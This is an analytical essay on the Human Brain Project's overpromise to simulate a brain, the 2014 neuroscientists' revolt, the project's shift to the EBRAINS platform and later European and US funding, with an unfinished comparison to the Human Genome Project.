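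Modellers also need a way to check their models, and lifelike behaviour is weak evidence because very different parameter values can produce the same behaviour. Bernard (2021) recalls in *The Beauty and the Beast* that he could make his first computer model, of the cerebellum, behave however he wished by adjusting its parameters.

Some important activity doesn't even show up in the usual recordings. Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, gives the example of "silent" inhibition. (Yves Frégnac is a French neuroscientist who took part in the project's first phase.) Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts and fires if it reaches −60. Its voltage settles at a weighted average of the voltages towards which its open channels pull it, and the weights are the channels' conductances, which measure how easily current flows through them. If the resting channels have a conductance of 10 and pull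 towards −70, and an incoming signal opens channels with a conductance of 2 that pull towards 0, the voltage becomes:

(10 × −70 + 2 × 0) / 12 = −58 millivolts

The neuron fires. Now suppose that inhibition opens further channels with a conductance of 10, which also pull towards −70. Without an incoming signal the neuron stays at −70, so its voltage gives no sign of the change. But the same signal as before now produces:

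(20 × −70 + 2 × 0) / 22 = −64 millivolts

This time the neuron does not fire. A simulation that left out the inhibition would match every voltage recording of the resting neuron and still get its response wrong. Frégnac uses this problem to criticise a test that two other neuroscientists proposed, in which an observer tries to distinguish recordings of a real brain from those of a simulated one.

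### Blue Brain and the ten-year promise

Markram had been working on a much smaller simulation since 2005, when he founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL with a supercomputer from IBM. The aim was to simulate a cortical column, a cluster of neurons in a rat's brain that some researchers consider a functional unit. In *Out of the Blue*, Lehrer (2008) reported that Markram had announced the column was running and said "now we just have to scale it up". When Lehrer asked whether a complete simulation would be conscious, Markram answered, "When I say everything, I mean everything." He also said the computer would be talking to people in ten years.

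He repeated the promise in July 2009 at TEDGlobal, a conference in Oxford whose talks reach a large audience online. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak at a later conference. He also said the model would reduce the need for animal experiments and lead to "very concrete solutions" for mental disorders, which he said affected two billion people.

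He said Blue Brain had by then simulated a circuit of about 10,000 neurons and 10 million synapses. His team could stimulate it and watch patterns of activity spread, but had not trained it to represent anything. The project did not publish a comprehensive peer-reviewed paper until 2015. Frégnac calls the model in that paper the most detailed simulation of a piece of cortex ever made. But he doubts that its lifelike waves of activity show that the details are correct, because much simpler models produce similar waves.

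Markram said in his talk that simulating one neuron took the power of one laptop. At that rate, simulating the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 8.6 million times as much computing power as Blue Brain's column. If computers double in power every two years, they become 32 times as powerful in ten years. A larger machine could close some of the remaining gap, but hardly a factor of more than 250,000. No one had a detailed map of the connections in a human brain, either. Markram's promise went far beyond the evidence available in 2009, so it was an overpromise even if he believed it.

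Markram soon described a more modest goal. In a 2011 interview that Frégnac quotes, he said he was building "a facility to build brain models" and that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped. Scientists would book time on it to test their ideas, as they do on a telescope. He later told Yong (2019), a journalist at *The Atlantic*, that he had never intended the simulation to do much by itself, which is hard to reconcile with the hologram. The ten-year promise reached far more people than the correction. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung called the promise a sound bite that had gone around the world.

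### The flagship contest

Markram found a sponsor in the European Commission, the EU's executive. In 2009 officials in its digital department were worried that Europe was falling behind the United States in computing. They started planning the FET Flagships, a scheme to offer a few projects about €1 billion each over ten years from EU and partner funds. The Commission invited proposals in July 2010 and narrowed the field to six finalists, including one to develop robot companions for citizens. In January 2013 it chose the Human Brain Project and a project on the material graphene.

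Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that a jury of 25 experts chose the project, and that at least one was a neuroscientist but most came from other fields. The Commission never published their names, saying secrecy protected them from personal and professional repercussions. Markram insisted his project "could not have been more rigorously reviewed". Without the names, outsiders could not judge whether the jury had the expertise to assess a promise about simulating neurons.

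Christoph Ebell, who became the project's executive director after the revolt, described how the claims had grown. Someone in a meeting would ask for a more exciting text, and then "you start promising more, and everyone starts repeating it". Ebell had a reason to blame the contest and his predecessors, but Frégnac also traces the overpromising to the size of the prize. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". These accounts are close to what Flyvbjerg's "survival of the unfittest" would predict for a contest on this scale.

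The contract that Markram and EPFL then signed differed from the winning proposal. Frégnac (2023), in *Flagship Afterthoughts*, writes that it gave more weight to databases and supercomputers and put information technology ahead of basic brain science. Restrictions on experiments with monkeys and other primates soon followed, without the unanimous agreement of the scientific directors. Frégnac thinks the changes were probably meant to satisfy the Commission's technology officials and reduce pressure from opponents of animal experiments. He had earlier written that the shift began in the last stage of the contest, when Markram and the physicist Karlheinz Meier strengthened the computing side of the bid. Either way, neuroscientists who had joined because of the original proposal were now in a project with different priorities.

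### Where the billion was to come from

The European Commission agreed to fund a consortium of more than 100 institutions in instalments. Its share was about half of the $1.3 billion that Scientific American wrongly said the EU had awarded Markram. Human Brain Project (2015), a set of slides for the project's funders, shows €500 million from the Commission and €500 million from partners. The Commission's planned grants totalled €481 million, starting with €54 million for the first phase.

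The other half of the budget depended on scientists who were not yet members. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, explained that these researchers would have to win grants for "partnering projects" from national or regional agencies. They would then apply to the Human Brain Project, whose managers could accept or reject them and would presumably expect them to share their data. Frégnac and Laurent called this half "entirely hypothetical". National governments were slow to commit, and the project eventually received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU.

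This arrangement gave outside scientists unusual power over the project. If enough of them refused to apply, the project would lose much of its promised budget and much of the data it needed for its simulations.

### The revolt of 2014

The first serious split came in 2011, while Markram and his colleagues were still writing the plan. Theoretical neuroscientists disagreed with him about its direction, and two of Europe's leading groups in the field, Germany's Bernstein Centers and the Gatsby unit in London, left before the grant started. Other laboratories refused to join because they thought the approach too narrow and likely to fail.

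The project began work in October 2013. Three months later, its leaders started planning the much larger second phase. An executive committee of Markram, Meier and the neurologist Richard Frackowiak controlled the plan. Stanislas Dehaene, a French neuroscientist who directed the research on cognition, saw no need to rewrite the project so soon and complained of "gobbledegook" and a lack of democratic review.

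In spring 2014 the committee decided to remove from the core programme Dehaene's subproject, which studied how the brain makes decisions and controls emotions. Dehaene withdrew from the second phase on 30 May. Eighteen laboratories left with the subproject, and a member of the project's internal scientific advisory board resigned. The leaders sent their plan to the Commission in June. Markram told the BBC that the cognitive research was "still there" and so was its leader, but this was true only of the first phase.

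On 7 July, critics sent the Commission an open letter, which they published online as *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon who had left the project, organised it with Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva. The signatories said that the project was "not on course" and criticised its narrow goals, its poor governance and its lack of openness. The Commission was about to review the plan for the second phase, and they had three main demands for the review:

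- Independent neuroscientists of high standing should carry it out.
- The process should be open, and the Commission should publish the reviewers' names.
- Members of the review panel should join an external steering committee, so that someone would make sure the project followed their recommendations.

If the Commission could not arrange this, the signatories wanted it to move the money to ordinary neuroscience grants, perhaps through the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research. If it did neither, they pledged not to apply for partnering projects and to urge their colleagues to do the same.

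Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* counted 154 signatories when the letter went to the Commission. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* put the number at 245 by that afternoon in New York and 379 the next day. The total reached 517 by 10 July, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), more than 700 by 24 July and more than 750 by early September. The later totals include students and researchers from outside Europe. The early list is more impressive because it includes many heads of institutes, as well as Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize three months later for their work on the brain.

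### The leaders' reply

The project's official reply was conciliatory. New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter* quotes a statement saying that the project's members were "saddened" but recognised that the signatories had important concerns and wanted to discuss them. Markram was less consistent. He told Science|Business that some concerns were valid and that the project's goals were not clear to everyone, but he told Scientific American that the critics believed rumours and "just want money for their next experiment".

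Markram supported this charge with figures from the project's open call for new members, which had attracted 400 proposals. The project accepted about 5 percent, which would leave some 380 rejected teams, more than enough to account for the early signatories. However, he did not show that the same people had signed, and several of the leading critics had given up places in the project. The signatories were also threatening to turn down money, though they wanted the Commission to spend it on grants that many of them could apply for.

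He also argued that neuroscientists had lost nothing, because the money came from an information technology budget. "It's a computing project," he told the BBC. In BBC News' *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*, Mainen replied that the leaders had sold it to the public as neuroscience and that about €50 million a year was supposed to come mostly from national science budgets. Mainen had the stronger argument, since official descriptions had listed insight into what makes people human first among the project's hoped-for results, new treatments for brain disease second, and computing third.

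Robert Madelin, the official in charge of the Commission's digital department, replied on 18 July. Horizon 2020 Projects' *Madelin responds to Human Brain Project criticism* (2014) quotes him as "pretty confident" that an evaluation already under way would resolve many of the concerns within a couple of months.

### Simulation without a hypothesis

In September 2014, Frégnac and Gilles Laurent, a neuroscientist based in Germany who had signed the letter, criticized the revised plan in *Nature* on scientific grounds. They argued that a large simulation is useful only if good data constrain it and it tests a precise hypothesis. The project lacked a detailed map of the brain's connections to guide its models, and laboratories had no common format for recording experiments done under different conditions. Most importantly, in their view, nobody had stated a biological hypothesis for the simulations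 to test.

Normally a modeller makes a prediction, an experimenter checks it and the modeller corrects the model. The project's leaders removed the means of correction when they cut experiments on brain function. Frégnac later warned that researchers who used simulations to fill gaps in the data might predict one missing value from another predicted value, and end up with invented data that described the model rather than the brain.

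Markram replied that neuroscience already had plenty of experiments but no plan for combining them. Scientists had published about 100,000 papers on the brain in the previous year, and he estimated that €50 million would pay for only another 200 to 500. He thought the money was better spent on a shared platform that would combine existing results and let researchers test their own hypotheses. He later argued, in a remark that Frégnac quotes, that even a failed simulation would be informative because it would show that the model still lacked something.

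Markram's argument for a shared platform is strong, and even the critics supported that part of the work, but it doesn't show that the platform could simulate a whole brain. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Yong that a simulation good enough to test ideas about the brain would require very advanced ideas about the brain, so it could hardly be an intermediate step. Researchers would also learn less from failure than Markram suggested, because in a model with millions of estimated values, they can't tell from a wrong result which values to correct.

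### The mediation and the end of the executive committee

The project's board began a mediation in October 2014 under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany. A committee of 27 scientists considered both sides' arguments, and all but two members agreed with the critics on nearly every point.

The committee was not entirely neutral. Committee member Peter Dayan had signed the open letter, and another member, Andreas Herz, had helped to lead the Bernstein network, which had left the project in 2011. On the other side, Marquardt's centre ran one of the project's supercomputers. But the most damaging findings did not depend much on anyone's sympathies. Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, some of which went to their own projects. Markram also sat on all the advisory boards, so he was advising himself.

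The mediators published their report in March 2015. The World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) quotes their conclusion that the project was "overly ambitious" about simulating the whole brain and about its likely health benefits. They wanted its leaders to divide the simulation into smaller, better-defined goals, restore the research on cognition and include primate experiments. They fully supported the databases and software. These later became EBRAINS, a research platform that an expert panel praised in 2024, according to Helmholtz's *Successful Pioneering Work* (2024).

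They also wrote that "unrealistic expectations" had led to a "loss of scientific credibility", though they seem to have meant the project's credibility more than that of neuroscience. Damage to the whole field was still only a worry. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) had reported suspicions that the public might become disillusioned with neuroscience as a whole if such projects failed.

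On 26 February 2015, three weeks before the mediators' report came out, the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee. On 18 March it accepted the report's recommendations and restored cognitive neuroscience to the core programme. A 22-member governing board replaced the committee, and every research group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years. The Human Brain Project later held an open call for work on cognition and chose four projects, worth €8 million in total.

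The Commission's own reviewers, whose names were again secret, also asked for governance changes that March, though much less explicitly. In slides for its funders, the project described their review as positive. Mainen said in September that the mediators had backed the critics but that he could not yet tell what would change in practice.

### How much of the dissent was about the promise

Neuroscientists had known about Markram's promise to simulate a brain since 2009, and the Commission had chosen the project in January 2013, but hundreds signed a protest letter only after the project's leaders had cut a subproject and its laboratories. They made demands about who would review the project and where the money would go, but did not ask Markram to withdraw his promise. Computing researchers inside the project, who were keeping their funding, had few complaints. Meier told *Nature* that his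 section was happy and suggested that biologists were less used to projects of this size.

The promise mattered more to those who had refused to join. They had no share of the project's money to defend, having turned it down because they thought the plan would probably fail. Some signatories made the same objection in 2014. Ray Dolan of University College London said people would no longer put up with "the PR fluff", and a Danish professor compared the project to science fiction.

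Many neuroscientists were also angry about a different promise, that experiments and theories of brain function would be central to the project. This promise had persuaded them to join, and Frégnac and Laurent wrote that they now felt the organisers had used their reputations to win the grant. Control and money therefore seem to explain the timing and size of the revolt better than the promise to simulate the brain in ten years. But that overpromise made the critics' case easier to accept, because few of their colleagues believed in the goal for which the critics had lost their funding.

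### Why sceptics had joined

Frégnac wrote in 2023 that most participants had been convinced from the start that a full simulation was unlikely within ten years. He added that most of them probably did not think a visionary project had to deliver what it had promised. He cited no survey to support this, and people tend to remember having had doubts after a failure. But in 2014, when the project was less than a year old, he and Laurent had already said that they joined despite disagreeing with parts of the proposal and with some of the promises used to sell it.

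By Frégnac's account, experimenters and physicists wanted money for risky research, theorists wanted a huge database, and computer scientists wanted faster machines. The project offered ten years of funding when most European grants lasted three or four, and Frégnac and Laurent thought such a chance was unlikely to come again. Many scientists also feared that the project would take money from basic research, which gave them another reason to join. Some who doubted Markram's method hoped that collecting so much data would turn up something unexpected.

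MacKenzie's certainty trough fits this case better than it fits the War on Cancer. The people who studied the brain most closely had strong doubts, while the Commission's officials stayed confident even after the open letter. But most of the doubters inside the project did not challenge the promise while it was helping to raise money, as American cancer researchers had done with the 1976 target. Frégnac and Laurent had trusted that the scientific plan would "take shape gradually and collectively". Instead, three people rewrote the plan within months, and sceptics who had tolerated the promise for the sake of the research no longer had a reason to tolerate it.

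## The Human Brain Project, 2015 to 2026: new goals, final verdicts and later funding

After the 2015 mediation, the Human Brain Project ran for eight more years with new leaders and a different purpose. Scientific leadership moved from EPFL to the Jülich research centre, where the neuroscientist Katrin Amunts became the project's scientific research director. Markram did not attend the closing events in 2023. By then the project's main product was EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers share brain data, maps and modelling software.

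### From a simulated brain to a shared platform

The formal goals changed more slowly than the leadership.

| Date | Stated objective |
|---|---|
| 2012, original proposal | Build a computing infrastructure for brain research worldwide, and "ultimately" emulate the brain's computational capabilities |
| 2016, first grant after the mediation | Integrate neuroscience data, reach a unified understanding of the brain and its diseases, and "ultimately" emulate its computational capabilities |
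| 2020, last grant | Turn the project into EBRAINS, a lasting European research infrastructure |
| 2023, final report | Establish EBRAINS, provide a detailed brain atlas, and increase the capacity to model brain networks |

Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, quote the 2012 aim from the grant proposal. That aim was more cautious than Markram's speeches because it set no date for the emulation, much as the National Cancer Act promised less than the campaign for it. In March 2015, the mediators asked for concrete goals that the project could reach in the time available. Even so, CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, gives emulation as the ultimate aim of the grant that began a year later. The decisive change came with the last grant, when the plan was for the flagship to end as a permanent infrastructure, according to RWTH Aachen's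 *Human Brain Project Specific Grant Agreement 3*.

The 2012 aim had also mentioned infrastructure, which made it easy to present EBRAINS as the project's purpose all along. In their summary, Pipa and colleagues describe the infrastructure as the project's specific objective and leave out the emulation, which they mention only in their history of the project. The consortium's members were more direct in a 2023 paper that Frégnac quotes, writing that a full replica of the brain was "neither achievable nor does it seem of clear practical use".

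Under the Jülich leadership, the project also moved away from Markram's cell-by-cell method and relied more on brain imaging and on models that average the activity of large groups of neurons. These models need far less computing power. Frégnac attributes the shift more to the change of governance than to any new way of looking at the brain, and he warns that averaging discards informative differences between cells.

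### The atlas and the brain-like computers

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* reports 3,137 publications over the ten years, 92 patent applications, 12 granted patents and 12 start-ups. By September 2023, EBRAINS offered about 160 software tools and had 8,475 users at roughly 1,500 institutions.

The human brain atlas is one of the platform's most popular tools. To make it, researchers cut post-mortem brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, scanned the slices and reassembled the images in three dimensions. Brains differ, so the maps give the probability that a point belongs to a certain area. If the point lies inside that area in seven brains out of ten, the probability is 70 percent. The atlas contains more than 200 of these maps, and scientists using it have identified six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. About 1,500 people a month used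 it in 2024. Its most detailed component, a reconstruction of a single brain called BigBrain, dates from 2013, so the project built partly on earlier work.

The project also worked on neuromorphic computers, whose circuits behave somewhat like networks of neurons. Their main advantage for brain research is speed. A supercomputer typically needs several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large, detailed network. At three minutes per second, simulating a single day would take 180 days, which is too slow for studying how a brain learns. The BrainScaleS machine in Heidelberg runs about 10,000 times faster than biology and could simulate a day in about nine seconds, though only for small networks. The SpiNNaker machine in Manchester runs at the speed of a real brain, which suits robots.

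Both machines came from earlier projects. The Human Brain Project paid for the software that let outside users run them, and it also supported a second generation of each. A company from the Technical University of Dresden now sells the newer version of SpiNNaker. Pipa and colleagues rate this field among the project's most successful.

### The epilepsy trial

Surgeons can treat some patients whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs by removing the tissue where seizures begin, but that tissue is hard to find. According to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, about 40 percent of these patients still have seizures after surgery, and the success rate has barely improved in 50 years.

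The EPINOV trial is testing whether a computer model of the patient's brain can help surgeons plan epilepsy surgery. Software uses one MRI scan to divide the brain into regions and a second to estimate how strongly they are connected. Each region gets a set of equations that can simulate switching between normal activity and a seizure. The software then adjusts the model until its simulated seizures resemble those recorded by electrodes in the patient's brain. The regions that most readily start seizures in the model become candidates for surgery.

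The earlier evidence is encouraging but limited. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, a review, describes a study of 53 past patients in which about six in ten of the regions the method picked were ones that doctors had also identified (a precision of 0.6). Agreement with doctors is an imperfect test because surgery guided by their judgement so often fails. A model that was better than the doctors would sometimes disagree with them, and only a trial that follows patients after surgery can show who was right.

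EPINOV began in June 2019 and recruited 356 patients in France (counts of participating hospitals range from 11 to 13). Its organisers presented two case studies at a conference in 2025. They expected the evaluation phase to end in late 2026 and the analysis to follow, so nobody yet knows whether patients in the trial did better with the model. Even if the result is good, hospitals would not get the software immediately, because the commercial version needs further clinical testing.

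It is also hard to say how much credit the Human Brain Project deserves. The idea behind the modelling software dates from 2008, and the trial was part of a separate French project, described in the Institute of Systems Neuroscience's *Closing ceremony of RHU EPINOV project* (2023). But Viktor Jirsa, the neuroscientist behind the method, said he could not have done the work outside EBRAINS, where he is now chief science officer. The trial does not fulfil even part of Markram's promise, because it uses models of brain regions rather than cells. Pipa and colleagues call personalised models an unforeseen advance, so these models are the project's nearest equivalent to the lucky discoveries that Hirschman thought ambitious plans produce.

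### Two verdicts

The European Commission published Pipa and colleagues' assessment in September 2024. The five experts concluded that the project had achieved impressive results and established a new paradigm of "digital neuroscience". They reported that it had exceeded its target on 9 of its 15 performance indicators, particularly those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS or contributing data and models to it. They gave no results for the other six.

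The detailed chapters are less positive than the summary. The panel found that the early research on cognition produced no major breakthroughs, that the work on brain-inspired AI was fragmented, and that the robotics research never had a successful overall strategy. It also doubted the user figures for EBRAINS, which do not separate regular users from people who logged in once.

Some of the panel's own numbers are similarly doubtful. It divided the project's 12 start-ups by the 249 neurotechnology companies in the participating countries and concluded that the project had increased the number of such companies in Europe by 4.8 percent. But one of the 12 is based in the United States and another sells data storage.

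In a 2023 paper, Frégnac reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He praised the atlases and the epilepsy models but found the results disappointing for the money, with the main ideas about how brains work largely unchanged. He also argued that nobody could properly measure the project's productivity. Its managers had revised many of the objectives, and the Commission had often replaced the expert reviewers between phases, so no common set of criteria covered the whole ten years. He thought that performance indicators, which come from industrial management, were a poor fit for basic research, where publishing a result can take several years.

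His remedy was to have the same experts follow a flagship from start to finish. The 2024 panel came fairly close, because its members had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, some of them throughout. This continuity made the panel less detached, since its members were judging a project that their own reviews had helped to steer. Commission officials also assisted the panel, and the three interviewees it named all came from the consortium.

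Frégnac was not a neutral judge either. He had worked on the first phase, was writing an opinion paper, and acknowledged never having used the project's technological platforms. His criticism of the evaluation is still convincing because it depends little on his view of the science, and the panel did not answer it with a list of the original goals and their outcomes.

Other scientists disagreed about what a project of this size should produce. Fred Wolf, a theorist who left after signing the 2014 letter, told Scientific American that ten years of work should have led to a conceptual breakthrough. John Ngai, the director of the American BRAIN Initiative, defended large-scale data collection when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. Ngai's standard is reasonable for a project that sets out to collect data, but the Human Brain Project won its grant by promising more than that.

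### How a project can pass its indicators and miss its promise

If managers decide halfway through a project to aim for 1,000 institutions using its platform, and 1,500 use it by the end, the project has reached 150 percent of its target. It would get the same score even if nobody had simulated a neuron. Managers who set a target late also know much more about what is feasible, so a high score mainly shows that they forecast the second half well.

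The project's results look very different when measured against its original promise. One of its most detailed structural models covers part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and contains about 5 million neurons. That is 500 times as many as in the circuit Markram described in 2009, but only one in 17,000 of the neurons in a human brain. The model also maps only where the neurons lie and how they connect, and a working simulation requires much more.

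Indicators can mislead even about the new goals. The project built a system that lets hospitals analyse patient data together without moving it. According to the project's final report, 60 hospitals had installed the system, which an indicator based on installations would have recorded as a success, but Pipa and colleagues found that its use had remained limited.

The managers had good reason to revise their goals. The mediators had told them to, and another eight years of work towards an unreachable target would have been a waste. But the revised score does not measure whether the project did what it had promised in order to win the money. Cancer researchers had less room to change how their success was measured, because the national death rate remained the same measure whoever ran the National Cancer Institute.

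### Who paid the €607 million

Pipa and colleagues wrote that the project had received €607 million in EU funding. A *Nature* report republished in *Scientific American* gave the same total but attributed only €406 million of it to the EU, which leaves €201 million from other sources.

The lower figure for the EU, €406 million, is almost certainly right. The EU and the partners were each supposed to provide €500 million, and the EU is unlikely to have exceeded its share by more than a fifth when the whole project fell far short of its promised €1 billion. The known grants are also consistent with the lower figure. The EU paid €54 million for the first phase and €89 million for the second, according to Nanowerk's *Human Brain Project receives 89 million euros from the European Commission*. It also supplied half of a €50 million award for supercomputing in 2018. That would leave €238 million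 for the last two phases, which together lasted more than five years.

On these figures, the EU provided 81 percent of its half and the partners provided 40 percent of theirs, though the total may not include everything that associated projects spent. Frégnac and Laurent had been right to doubt that the partners would provide their half.

### Money for EBRAINS and the end of the flagships

In March 2023, six months before the project ended, the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. After negotiations, the Commission reopened the call in June, and in January 2024 it launched a follow-on project, EBRAINS 2.0, with €38 million until 2026. Frégnac mentions that EBRAINS had unsuccessfully requested several dozen administrative posts, probably in the same application. If so, the rejection may have had more to do with management than science.

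The new grant averages about €13 million a year over three years, compared with about €41 million a year from the EU during the flagship. Some drop was inevitable, since the flagship had also paid for the research of hundreds of scientists. But the episode shows that the Commission did not consider itself obliged to support EBRAINS.

The Commission had already abandoned plans for new flagships. In early 2019, Scientific American's *Europe's Next Big-Budget Science Projects* reported that six teams, selected from 16 proposals, would each receive €1 million to develop a detailed plan for a flagship. Up to three were to start in 2021. Chemistry World's *European commission to scrap €1 billion research flagships* then reported that the Commission had announced, during the contest, that its next research programme would not include any new flagships. The three existing ones, on graphene, the brain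 and quantum technologies, would continue. Physik Journal (2019) noted that the six candidates, whose subjects included medicine, solar energy, AI and cultural heritage, might still get support as "large-scale research initiatives". It added that early drafts of the new programme had raised doubts about the flagship format a year earlier.

The Commission ended the flagship scheme for every subject, including those with no connection to the brain, while the better-regarded graphene project was still running. That counts against blaming the Human Brain Project, though its troubles can hardly have helped. If its broken promise did contribute, it mostly hurt people in other fields, such as solar engineers and historians, who lost a way of getting funding. Neuroscientists were no worse off than anyone else, though Frégnac thinks a second brain flagship is unlikely in the same form.

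The EU continued to support brain research after 2023. Pipa and colleagues describe plans for a European Partnership for Brain Health, in which EBRAINS would play a key role, and list later EU projects that use the platform for health research. They give no budget for the partnership. Total funding for European neuroscience is difficult to calculate because much of the money comes from national agencies and general research grants. The European evidence therefore rules out a complete withdrawal of funding but not a moderate decline.

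### American brain research budgets

The United States started its own large programme, the BRAIN Initiative, in 2013. It concentrates on tools for recording and mapping the brain and has regular public accounts. If the Human Brain Project had damaged confidence in neuroscience everywhere, the effect might show in American budgets.

At first sight, the budget figures show a collapse. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains that the money comes from a base amount that Congress votes each year and a supplement whose yearly amounts the 21st Century Cures Act fixed in advance in 2016. The figures for 2026 come from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

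| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |

The total mostly grew in the decade to 2025 because of the funding schedule Congress set in the 2016 Cures Act, but it fell by 53 percent between 2023 and 2025. That schedule also accounted for the entire $359 million drop and almost all of the rise in 2026.

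A 2025 law cut Cures Act spending on brain research and precision medicine, which adapts treatment to the individual patient, by a total of $280 million (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The BRAIN Initiative lost $81 million of this, so precision medicine, about which Markram had made no promises, must have lost about $199 million.

The 2023 cut in base funding is harder to dismiss, because Congress chose to make it. Congress removed $238 million in the same year that the Cures Act supplement rose by $298 million, so it seems to have replaced permanent money with temporary money. The programme's total budget still grew slightly that year. But Congress did not restore the base when the supplement shrank, as a legislature strongly enthusiastic about brain research might have done.

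The last of the Cures Act money was for fiscal 2026. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million in 2027 to fill the gap. If the base stayed unchanged, the programme would have $234 million, 45 percent less than the year before. In its June analysis, *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), COSSA expected the new fiscal year to begin under a temporary budget while Congress continued to negotiate.

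### Frégnac's winter

In 2023 Frégnac warned that neuroscience might suffer its own version of the AI winter. Such winters, he wrote, occur "when the promises are too high." He recalled the 1973 report in which Lighthill told the British government's science funders that no part of AI had yet had the impact its researchers had promised.

The figures up to 2026 do not show a winter of that kind. The Commission funded EBRAINS after first refusing to. Congress passed the Cures Act, which provided ten years of extra money for brain research, two years after the European revolt made headlines worldwide. China started a national brain project in 2021, and in 2023 Japan hoped to run its own for 15 years in total. The Transmitter's *Amid funding uncertainty, neuroscientists report a mix of cynicism, persistence* (2026) describes two years of turmoil in federal funding for American neuroscientists,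 but cancelled grants and slow payments have affected many other sciences too.

At least in Europe, trust suffered more visibly than funding. Jorge Mejias, an Amsterdam neuroscientist who joined the project in 2019, said that scepticism left over from the early disputes "kept dragging a little bit". Pipa and colleagues also found that those disputes still divided the field years later. This evidence concerns opinions of the project and does not show that reviewers rejected unrelated neuroscience because of it.

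However, the American budgets are a weaker test of Congress's faith in brain research than they look. The Cures Act set the supplement years in advance, so most of the figures could have stayed the same even if Congress had lost faith after 2016. Fiscal 2027 is the first year in a decade in which the programme's whole budget depends on a new vote.

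## Two comparison projects: the human genome and graphene

Genomics is a good test of whether a field always suffers when a large promise fails. The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, worked out the order of nearly all the chemical units in human DNA, but many of the medical advances its supporters had described came much later or not at all. The Graphene Flagship is a closer match for the Human Brain Project. Both won the same contest, started in the same month and had the same nominal budget, and each missed one of its most prominent aims.

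### The technical goal of the genome project

DNA is a long chain of units called bases, and a human genome has about 3 billion of them. Two US agencies, NIH and the Department of Energy, planned to read the whole sequence in 15 years for about $3 billion. They set interim targets, first for maps of known landmarks on the DNA and then for the sequence itself.

| Target | Result | Reached |
|---|---|---|
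| Map of inherited markers, with 600 to 1,500 of them | 3,000 markers | 1994 |
| Map of physical positions, with 30,000 markers | 52,000 markers | 1998 |
| 95% of the gene-containing DNA, at 99.99% accuracy | 99% of it, at that accuracy | 2003 |

An accuracy of 99.99 percent allows one error in every 10,000 bases, or about 300,000 errors in 3 billion. The managers revised their targets several times, and in 1998 they moved the planned finish from 2005 to 2003, after a private company said it would finish first. Targets set late in a project are easier to meet, as the Human Brain Project's indicators showed. But the genome project also met its original terms, finishing two years early and within budget.

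When officials declared the sequence complete in April 2003, about 8 percent of the genome was still missing. Most of the missing DNA was highly repetitive. Machines of the time read DNA in short pieces, and scientists often couldn't tell where a piece that occurs hundreds of times belonged. A different group of scientists published the first sequence without gaps in 2022, and the Y chromosome followed in 2023. The project had met its official target, which covered only the gene-containing part of the genome, but calling the sequence "complete" was an exaggeration.

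### The medical promises

The Human Genome Project had no written specification for its medical benefits. Time's *The Gene Hunt* reports that James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, told a congressional hearing that scientists could have "the ultimate tool for understanding ourselves at the molecular level". Congress promptly voted more than $31 million for genome research, then $53 million for fiscal 1989.

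The most notorious claim appeared in an October 1989 editorial in Science. The journal's editor, Daniel Koshland, argued that the sequence would help researchers understand manic depression, schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. He called for "an early solution that involves prevention, not caretaking" for mental illness, and wrote that many mentally ill people were homeless. He compared neglecting them to buying iron lungs for polio victims at the expense of work on a vaccine.

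Later versions of the claim are stronger. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Great Expectations*, the editorial said that sequencing could lead to a cure for mental illness and so keep many people from becoming homeless. Koshland hadn't mentioned a cure or given a date. *The Eugenics of Normalcy* (Hubbard, Wald and Hildyard, 1993) complained that molecular biologists now claimed to link DNA sequences to homelessness itself. Koshland hadn't written that either, though the complaint may refer to other statements. The claim seems to have grown as people repeated it, much as "cure by 1976" did.

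Even the original editorial was too hopeful about mental illness. Koshland acknowledged that mental illnesses probably involved many genes and would be harder to unravel than cystic fibrosis, which comes from a single faulty gene. One foundation had just spent $120 million in four years on cystic fibrosis alone. The evidence in 1989 supported the claim that a sequence would help find disease genes, but not the claim that prevention would soon follow.

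Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson as head of the NIH programme, came closest to making a dated medical forecast. Collins (1999), in *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, described an imaginary visit to the doctor in 2010, in which a young man uses genetic tests to plan how to avoid common diseases. Others were vaguer. Sinsheimer (1991), in *The Human Genome Initiative*, wrote that the project would expose genetic flaws and "hopefully" alleviate them.

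### Early opposition and shared control

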